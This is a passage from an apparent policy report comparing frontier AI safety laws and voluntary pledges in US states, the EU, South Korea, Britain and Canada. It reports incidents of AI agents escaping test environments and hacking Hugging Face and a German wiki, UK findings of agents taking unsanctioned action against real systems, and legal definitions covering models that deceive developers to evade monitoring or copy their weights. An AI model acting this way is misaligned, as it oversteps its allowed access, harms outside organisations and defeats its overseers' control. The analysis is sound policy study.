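In its explanation, Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also noted that federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The company kept or added other commitments, including outside reviews of its risk reports, and the institute's panel still judged its framework the most detailed in the industry.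 There is some merit in openly withdrawing a promise that a company does not expect to keep, since such a promise is worth little.

Critics mainly object that a pause pledge matters only when pausing would hurt the developer, which is just when competitors are likely to be pressing ahead. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stelling and colleagues also point out that if several developers make promises that measure acceptable risk against one another, one company that lowers its standards lowers the baseline for all of them.

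Other companies have made similar changes. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their commitments to pause. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision let the company justify a deployment by showing that the model added little risk beyond competitors' models. The revision also replaced a numerical example, AI research at twice its recent pace, with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In August 2025 xAI changed many instances of "would" to "may" and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the Google DeepMind and xAI changes, unlike Anthropic's.

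The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons. Anthropic appears to have met this condition, and Google DeepMind and xAI may not have. It is less clear whether the clause also lets a company give up the pledge to withhold a dangerous model, because the clause refers to changes in how companies meet the commitments, not to dropping them.

Anthropic's argument against pausing alone also supports a rule that binds every developer, because no developer would then fall behind by stopping. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support. But as the Future of Life Institute notes, they would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, did so at the same time and under verifiable terms. They did not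 define what would trigger a pause or who would judge compliance, and no company offered to pause first.

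## American law on frontier AI: state statutes and bills in Congress

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework, as many already did voluntarily, and that hold each developer liable if it doesn't follow its own. None of these laws requires a developer to pause. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, and much of the debate there is about whether a federal law should replace the state ones.

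### The developer writes its own legal standard

A building code might specify how long a fire door must withstand a fire, so that an inspector can test the door against the code. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, leaves the equivalent decisions to the developer. A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it approaches ten matters. These include:

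- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the safeguards the developer applies in response;
- its use of outside evaluators;
- its protection of unreleased model weights;
- the risks of using a model inside the company.

The act sets no thresholds and prescribes no safeguards, but it penalises a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

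In a deception case, the state must show that a statement was likely to mislead consumers. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law even if no consumer read the framework, and the state does not have to prove that anyone was harmed.

Legislators chose this design because they could not know which tests would matter in two years, and because the developers knew most about the risks. California's legislature cited the aim to "leverage industry expertise" in its findings. New York's legislature repeated that phrase in its own findings, along with California's statement that published frameworks were already an industry best practice.

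*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the policy institute CSIS, compares six state bills with international and industry texts. It concludes that the most demanding bills failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. One of the industry texts was a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators and published while they were discussing the main state bills. The pattern fits the stage theory, since the statutes borrowed from promises that companies had already made. But it would also appear if companies had enough influence to stop anything stricter.

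### One breach, from framework to penalty

Suppose a developer's framework contains this sentence: "Any model that passes our hacking threshold will run only on a network with no internet connection." The promise could lead to a penalty in four steps:

1. **The promise becomes binding.** The developer has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million last year. It must therefore publish a framework and comply with it.
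2. **The developer breaks it.** A new model passes the threshold, and engineers in a hurry test it on a connected network. This is a violation whether or not the model does any damage.
3. **The state finds out.** An employee who manages such risks tells the Attorney General. The act forbids the company to retaliate.
4. **The Attorney General sues.** Nobody else can seek the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million.

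The same episode could involve other violations. If the company had assured the public that it isolated all such models, it may have made a materially false statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Failing to report a critical safety incident would be another violation. Three violations would bring the maximum penalty to $3 million. But the act does not define how to count violations, so a court might treat ten test runs on the connected network as one violation or ten.

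The maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to the framework duty, and far less for the leading developers. Amendments had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A penalty this small will not deter a company that expects to earn much more by releasing a model early. The finding of a breach may matter more than the fine, because SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact and an injured person could cite the breach in a negligence case.

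A developer whose escaped model broke into another company's computers for a weekend and hurt nobody might not have to report it, because the break-in could fall outside all four kinds of critical safety incident the act defines. Two involve death or bodily injury, one after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights and the other after the developer loses control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The fourth, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

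### How a developer can limit its exposure

As in deception law, vague promises are safer for a developer than specific ones. The act requires a developer to address all ten matters but sets no minimum for what it must promise on any of them. Publication still puts some pressure on developers, because researchers, journalists and customers can compare their frameworks.

A developer may also change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish the change, which leaves a possible loophole. The act does not clearly prevent a developer from changing its framework, releasing a model the next day and publishing the change three weeks later. A court might hold that only the published version counts, since the act requires the developer to publish the framework it follows. The act also sets no standard for the developer's justification for a change, so "our competitors have released similar models"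 would apparently be enough.

A company can also keep some of its promises outside its SB 53 framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. The Attorney General can enforce the compliance framework, but would have difficulty enforcing a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy still has some legal significance, because SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk.

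Federal customers can also weaken the duty, because SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a defence contract required a company to supply a model in a way that the company's own framework ruled out, California might be unable to enforce the framework on that point.

### Three statutes with nearly the same text

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) contains the final version of the RAISE Act. Governor Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as aligning New York's law with California's. Illinois followed on 6 July with its General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The three states' acts use the same definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and a catastrophic risk, and the same list of ten matters.

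| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten matters | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | Same wording as California |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having grounds to believe, that it happened | 72 hours after having grounds to believe that it happened |
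| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Third-party evaluation | Optional, but the developer must report how far it used outsiders | Same as California | Yearly independent audit of compliance |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
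| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |

Under all three acts, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries, although OpenAI's agents escaped during internal use. Developers may black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

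Frontier developers with yearly revenue of $500 million or less do not need a framework, but they must still publish the basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The main penalty section in each act applies only to large developers, so a start-up that trained a very powerful model and hid an incident would break the law without facing that section's fines. A state might still sue it under a more general statute.

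New York's new office can consider rules that add reporting duties, such as requiring a developer to report what it learned after an incident. A New York developer also needs the office's agreement for any schedule of internal-risk summaries other than the quarterly one, whereas a California developer may set a different schedule itself if it is reasonable. The office's rules probably could not set a limit on risk, because the act leaves thresholds to the developer.

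New York and Illinois also forbid large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The requirement works more like a register than a licence, because the statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and neither act lets officials reject it on the ground that a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file pays $1,000 a day, plus its unpaid share of the cost of running the scheme.

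### The Illinois audit

Illinois's main addition is an audit requirement, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two laws. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with its framework and with the act's publication duties. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

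The developer must give the auditor whatever material is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has materially deviated and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive a redacted copy.

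An auditor with access to the right records could find the connected network in the example above, which an outsider could not find from published documents. Lack of such access limited every study of voluntary compliance. But a developer with an undemanding framework could pass the audit easily, because the auditor checks the company against that framework. The enacted Illinois text does not require anyone outside the company to test a model, although CSIS groups the requirement with mandatory model evaluations. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do for financial audits, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

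### Enforcement so far

By December 2026 only California's framework duty was in force. The most prominent case so far is California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on the company in late September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations.

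The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53. The older laws help the state because they do not depend on what OpenAI wrote in its framework and they allow a court to order changes. The Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could support a claim under it. Still, the choice suggests that general law may be at least as useful to a prosecutor as the new statute when something goes wrong.

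The complaint also shows a weakness in incident reporting. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had left the test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring has longer to report. In New York and Illinois, the reporting period starts once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. That rule is stricter with a company that had the evidence but did not draw the conclusion, though it doesn't help if the company never looked.

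### Washington against the states

State leaders presented their laws partly as substitutes for federal action. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Gavin Newsom justified California's role by citing "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois told reporters that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald.

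The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried since 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to attach federal preemption to the annual defence bill also failed that autumn.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). CSIS adds that the order creates a task force to bring the lawsuits and outlines limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws.

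The order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a court that a particular law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. No federal statute sets rules for frontier AI safety. The threat to funding may worry states more, but Hochul still signed the first version of the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following year.

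Only Congress can displace the state laws generally. In March 2026 the White House sent it recommendations for a national AI law with seven parts, one of which would preempt "cumbersome" state laws. CSIS describes the document as lean and says it aims for a light-touch federal law that would override existing and future state rules. That law would remove enforceable duties, such as the Illinois audit, and might not replace them with anything comparable.

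There is a reasonable case for a single national law. A developer trains a model once and offers it in every state, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rules for the whole country. Federal agencies also hold the classified information that some tests require. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois act as adding to an emerging patchwork. That patchwork may grow as New York's office writes rules and legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts consider bills.

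The frontier AI laws that states have enacted largely overlap. They share definitions and whole paragraphs, and a company that met New York's rules and the Illinois audit requirement would also comply with most of California's act. Complaints about conflicting state laws are stronger for AI regulation as a whole, where states have introduced hundreds of bills on many subjects, than for frontier safety.

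The three states can also let developers follow federal rules in place of state ones if the federal standards are about as strong. California and New York may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to their own, and a developer can then choose to follow it instead. Illinois allows federal compliance to substitute for its act more broadly, but only if the federal text also requires comparable third-party audits.

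The same clauses can make federal guidance, which is normally not binding, enforceable under state law. Once a state has designated a guidance document and a developer has chosen to follow it, the developer violates state law if it fails to meet the document's standards. A federal agency could therefore write a voluntary reporting standard that became enforceable in California without a vote in Congress.

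### Proposals in Congress

Several federal proposals appeared in 2026. In the House, a draft Great American AI Act came out in June and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July, with revisions by Representative Lori Trahan in November. A SAFE AI Act also exists in outline. CSIS finds that the core elements of the state laws, especially the published safety framework, are inspiring a possible federal bill. A bill limited to these elements would codify existing promises nationally but change little for developers that already comply with SB 53, unless it also removed the stronger parts of the New York and Illinois laws.

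Senate negotiators have discussed a much stronger bill, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a September Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. They had published no text by 14 September, so the details may have changed.

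Their draft would impose a duty of care on companies with the most advanced models, which Reuters identified as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A developer can comply with a state law such as SB 53 by following a weak framework, but under a duty of care the framework's weakness could be evidence against the company. A court or agency would probably still look at existing safety frameworks to decide what a careful developer does.

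The draft would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. This is closer than the state laws to the Seoul pledge to withhold dangerous models, though an official could make the decision instead of the company. The government has already restricted models without such a law, through its export-control directive of June 2026. A statute could set a safety standard for such decisions and provide a clear route of appeal, which would protect both developers and the public.

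In return, the draft would override state AI laws. Whether this would be a good exchange depends on points the negotiators had not settled, including how much power the government would have to block a model and who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models. If companies did their own testing, officials would have to rely on the developer's evidence when deciding whether to block its model. Cruz described the talks as covering catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. The state laws also cover cyberattacks and models that evade human control, so a federal law limited to these threats could leave a gap if it displaced them.

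Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety, then said in September that the committee might hold one. Control of Congress changes in January 2027 because Democrats won the midterm elections, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. In the privacy debate, Democrats wanted federal law to set a minimum and leave stronger state rules in place. If they take the same view of AI, supporters of full preemption will have to offer more in exchange for it than they did in 2025. To enact a law that preserved the state rules, Democrats would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. The New York act and the first parts of the Illinois act take effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress is due to begin.

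## Frontier AI rules outside the United States

American state legislators wrote developers' existing promises into law. The EU enacted broad duties in 2024 and then had experts write a voluntary code explaining how a company could meet them. South Korea has also passed a statute. Britain and Canada began with voluntary arrangements and planned to legislate, but neither has done so.

### Four duties in the EU's AI Act

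The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added them after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving these models to codes of conduct. CSIS notes that member states were reluctant from the start to impose obligations on frontier developers. The European Parliament wanted binding rules. The final act combined binding rules with codes through co-regulation.

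The European Union's *Article 55* applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their developers must:

1. evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
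4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it learns that the model will. The developer may argue that the model is less capable than its training suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as part of the group. CSIS cites estimates from May 2026 that three models exceeded California's threshold and about fifteen more fell between the two thresholds.

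Article 55 scores high on two of the three measures of hardness, obligation and delegation, but low on the third, precision. It doesn't specify which tests to run, how much risk is too much, or how many days a company has to report an incident.

### What a signature is worth

The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of that detail. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models, and its third chapter, on safety and security, covers the four duties above.

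A company joins the code when a senior executive signs a form. A signatory can show that it complies with the act by following the code, because the AI Office and a board of member states' representatives have assessed it as adequate. The table draws on guidelines from the European Commission (2025) and its *General FAQ* on signing.

| | A company that signs | A company that does not |
|---|---|---|
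| How it shows compliance | By following the code | By "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses |
| What it must explain | The measures it takes under the code | Its own measures and why they satisfy the act, for instance by comparing them with the code |
| Supervision | Focused on whether it follows the code | Possibly more requests for information and for access to models |
| Fines | The Commission may treat adherence as a mitigating factor | No credit for adherence |

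Signing the EU's code of practice does not guarantee that a company is complying with the AI Act. Only formal European technical standards create a legal presumption of conformity, and the code is a temporary substitute until those exist. A signatory can withdraw from the code at any time, but Article 55 of the Act still applies to it.

The code also becomes a benchmark for companies that refuse to sign it if they have to explain how their own measures compare with it. The AI Act also lets the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation, which would give the code "general validity" throughout the EU. So far the Commission has only endorsed this code as an adequate voluntary tool.

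In September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list has shrunk since 2025, when TechInformed counted more than 25. No leading Chinese developer is on it. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

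Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice at all. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The second objection is about law as well as cost, because a code that explains a statute has no obvious authority to add duties to it. Opponents of third-party evaluation made the same argument throughout the drafting.

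### How company frameworks became the safety chapter

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) resembles the Seoul commitments. Each signatory writes a safety framework, defines levels of risk, decides in advance which levels are acceptable, and proceeds with a model only if its risks are acceptable. The chapter therefore keeps the Seoul pledge to withhold a dangerous model, a pledge that the American state laws left out. Companies still set their own limits, but they have to justify them to the AI Office.

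The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, observed that the code's third draft drew largely on companies' existing safety practices and on voluntary international obligations that they should already have been meeting. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found that the code and companies' published frameworks largely align. CSIS attributes this mainly to the small number of people and companies involved. Yoshua Bengio, for example, publicly supported California's first frontier AI bill, which was vetoed, and shortly afterwards began chairing one of the code's working groups.

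Companies have since adapted their own documents to the code. OpenAI publishes a Frontier Governance Framework that builds on its voluntary Preparedness Framework and explains how its practices align with the code and other legal requirements.

The code is more exact than its sources on some points. For example, it sets deadlines for reporting incidents, which the Seoul text does not. According to CSIS's summary, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms.

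The experts published three drafts before the final version. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) dropped the previously planned numerical performance indicators and contained 16 commitments for the most capable models. The final safety chapter has ten, partly because the drafters merged some of them. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that the third draft covered fewer risks and seemed to protect whistleblowers less, but made it harder for companies to avoid independent assessment.

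That last change was the most disputed. Article 55 requires evaluation but doesn't say an outsider must do it. The trade association CCIA objected to "burdensome external risk assessments", according to Euronews (2025). *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, argued that parts of the draft went beyond the act and would use up limited risk-management resources without clear benefit. Its milder complaint, that the ecosystem was not ready, gets some support from the Commission's own guidelines, which acknowledge that external evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may at first be inconsistent.

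On the other side, Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The *Position Statement* from interface, a policy institute, compared AI models with syringes and boilers, which EU law already subjects to third-party assessment. It also pointed out that the largest online platforms undergo outside scrutiny every year under the Digital Services Act, even though their assessors were also new to the job. The platform example is stronger, because AI evaluators mostly lack the kind of settled standards that boiler inspectors apply.

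The final text keeps the requirement, with two exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators assess its model unless the model has already been proven comparably safe or the signatory cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. The signatory must give evaluators adequate access, which can include a version of the model with few safeguards. The first exception could cover many routine updates. The second depends on what counts as a reasonable effort, and a company that offers little money or time may find that no suitable evaluator accepts.

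Some members of the European Parliament objected to the process as well as the result. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes their complaint that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while the Parliament was not consulted on significant changes. Although the companies' critics could now cite a statute, they still lacked equal access to the drafting.

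### The first months of enforcement

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

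These powers began on schedule, although the EU delayed other parts of the act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

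The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026), and the developers of the most capable models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The act allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

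OpenAI and Anthropic received requests too. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient.

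The investigations may fail because the act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Some lawyers argue that the act therefore doesn't cover incidents during testing. But Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's "development", developers must notify the Commission of some models before releasing them, and the Commission's guidelines count cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights as serious incidents. Those guidelines aren't binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. If the lawyers are right, the EU's rules wouldn't cover the internal use during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, whereas California's much lighter act at least requires summaries of internal risks.

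Detection is another weakness, as it is in the American state laws. OpenAI filed an incident report with the EU after its agents took over a German wiki, but outside researchers had discovered the takeover (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, no fine or recall under these rules had become public. The Commission's first choice is technical talks with companies, and it reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

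The AI Office also has few people for the work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, puts its staff at 145, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Soares also reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A large fine against an American AI developer would probably provoke a similar reaction.

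### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The South Korean companies Samsung and Naver were among the first to sign the Seoul commitments in May 2024. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Legislators had been introducing AI bills since 2020, and the act merged 19 of them, so the Seoul summit can't have started the process. Much of the act promotes the domestic AI industry.

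The act's safety duties for large models broadly resemble the Seoul procedure. A company whose AI system passes a computing threshold must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, maintain a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government's implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's, and adds other criteria, including how advanced the system is. The act does not require the company to publish a safety framework or withhold a dangerous model.

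If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents, investigate and order the company to stop or correct the practice. It can fine a company for breaching these safety duties only if the company disobeys the order, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a company able to train such a model, the order and the publicity would matter far more than the fine.

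The act therefore scores high on obligation and gives a ministry real authority, but it asks for less than the EU does. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that, as of July 2026, no jurisdiction in its sample outside the EU imposed a binding evaluation duty on model developers. A Korean risk assessment may well include tests, but the company has more freedom than in the EU to decide whether to run them.

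### Britain's postponed bill

Britain came close to following the stage theory exactly. It set up an institute to test models under the voluntary Bletchley agreements. The Labour Party then promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July but did not list a bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation the following year would make the testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

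*The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had held the bill back because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. That June, the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, after a long dispute in the House of Lords over the use of creative work to train AI. The first reason concerns how AI should be regulated, while the second concerns what else belongs in the same bill, though a broader bill also has more opponents. By late 2026 Parliament had not passed the law.

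The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, continued to test models by agreement with their developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* reports that the institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. The institute can publish such findings but has no statutory power to make a developer act on them.

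### Canada's code without an act

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of Bill C-27, a 2022 privacy bill. In September 2023, while the bill was pending, the government launched a voluntary code for developers and managers of advanced generative AI, explicitly as a stopgap until the act could take effect. Developers of publicly available systems promised, among other things, risk assessments, adversarial testing and third-party audits before release.

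Critics of the bill, which lapsed in January 2025, complained that the government had consulted too little before introducing it and had left basic questions, such as which systems counted as "high-impact", to later regulations. The minister responded in late 2023 with amendments so extensive that the parliamentary committee had a substantially different bill to study. Evan Solomon, who became AI minister in May 2025, said the government would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and would not simply revive the old act. The 2026 privacy bill leaves AI out, so in late 2026 the stopgap was still in place with no date for its replacement.

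Foreign trade rules once pushed Britain and Canada to pass privacy laws, but the EU's AI rules create no similar pressure. Any developer that offers its model in the EU must comply with the AI Act, wherever it is based, and a similar law in its home country would not make access easier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* describes a debate over whether European practice will spread anyway. One side argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and produce the extra paperwork only for Europe. The other replies that the code's safety measures change the model itself, so keeping a separate version for each market would cost too much. In either case, the rules would affect companies' conduct and need not lead to a British or Canadian statute.

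### What a waiting regulator changes

Events in 2026 allow a rough before-and-after comparison within the EU. In the spring, the Commission wanted to know more about Anthropic's model Mythos. After four or five meetings with the company, it still could not say whether it would get access, whereas OpenAI had offered access to one of its own models, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported. Both companies had signed the code, so signing did not by itself determine whether the Commission got access. Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. When the AI Office later found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient, it could send a formal request.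 Britain's institute has no equivalent power if a developer declines to cooperate.

The two codes differ most in what happens when a company withdraws. If OpenAI left the European code, it would still owe the four duties, but proving compliance would take more work. A company that left the Canadian code would be free of all its promises, except any that general law might still enforce.

But writing the statute first also limits what a code can contain. Opponents of third-party evaluation could argue that the AI Act did not require it, and the EU's final code allows two exceptions to it. Canada had no statute limiting what its code could ask for. The Canadian code calls for third-party audits before release and has neither exception, but no regulator can check whether a company has commissioned an audit.

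## What drops out when AI commitments become law

The legislatures of California and New York each passed a much stricter frontier AI bill before adopting their current laws. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's Senate Bill 1047 in September 2024. New York legislators passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, then largely rewrote it to satisfy Governor Kathy Hochul. The drafts and committee papers show when each duty was dropped and, in some cases, why.

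Some of the dropped duties were company promises, and others were legislators' own ideas. Developers pledged at Seoul to have outsiders test their models and to withhold dangerous ones. They never promised to build a shutdown switch, and none of their pledges dealt with renting out computing power.

### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to have a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. It would have barred them from releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly grave harm. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the scheme.

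Legislators softened California's SB 1047 before they passed it. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, they removed a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and adopted "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. In exchange, developers would publish protocols they would otherwise have sent only to the regulator. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* describes a more important change, which Anthropic had requested. Under this change, the Attorney General could sue over careless safety practices only if critical harm was imminent or had occurred.

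Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) agreed that "safety protocols must be adopted" but made three objections. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. It applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. And it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. The message did not argue specifically against the shutdown duty, the audits or the duties on computing providers.

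Newsom then commissioned a group of experts, who favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation in their June 2025 report. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, used their recommendations to shape SB 53.

### The duty to withhold a dangerous model

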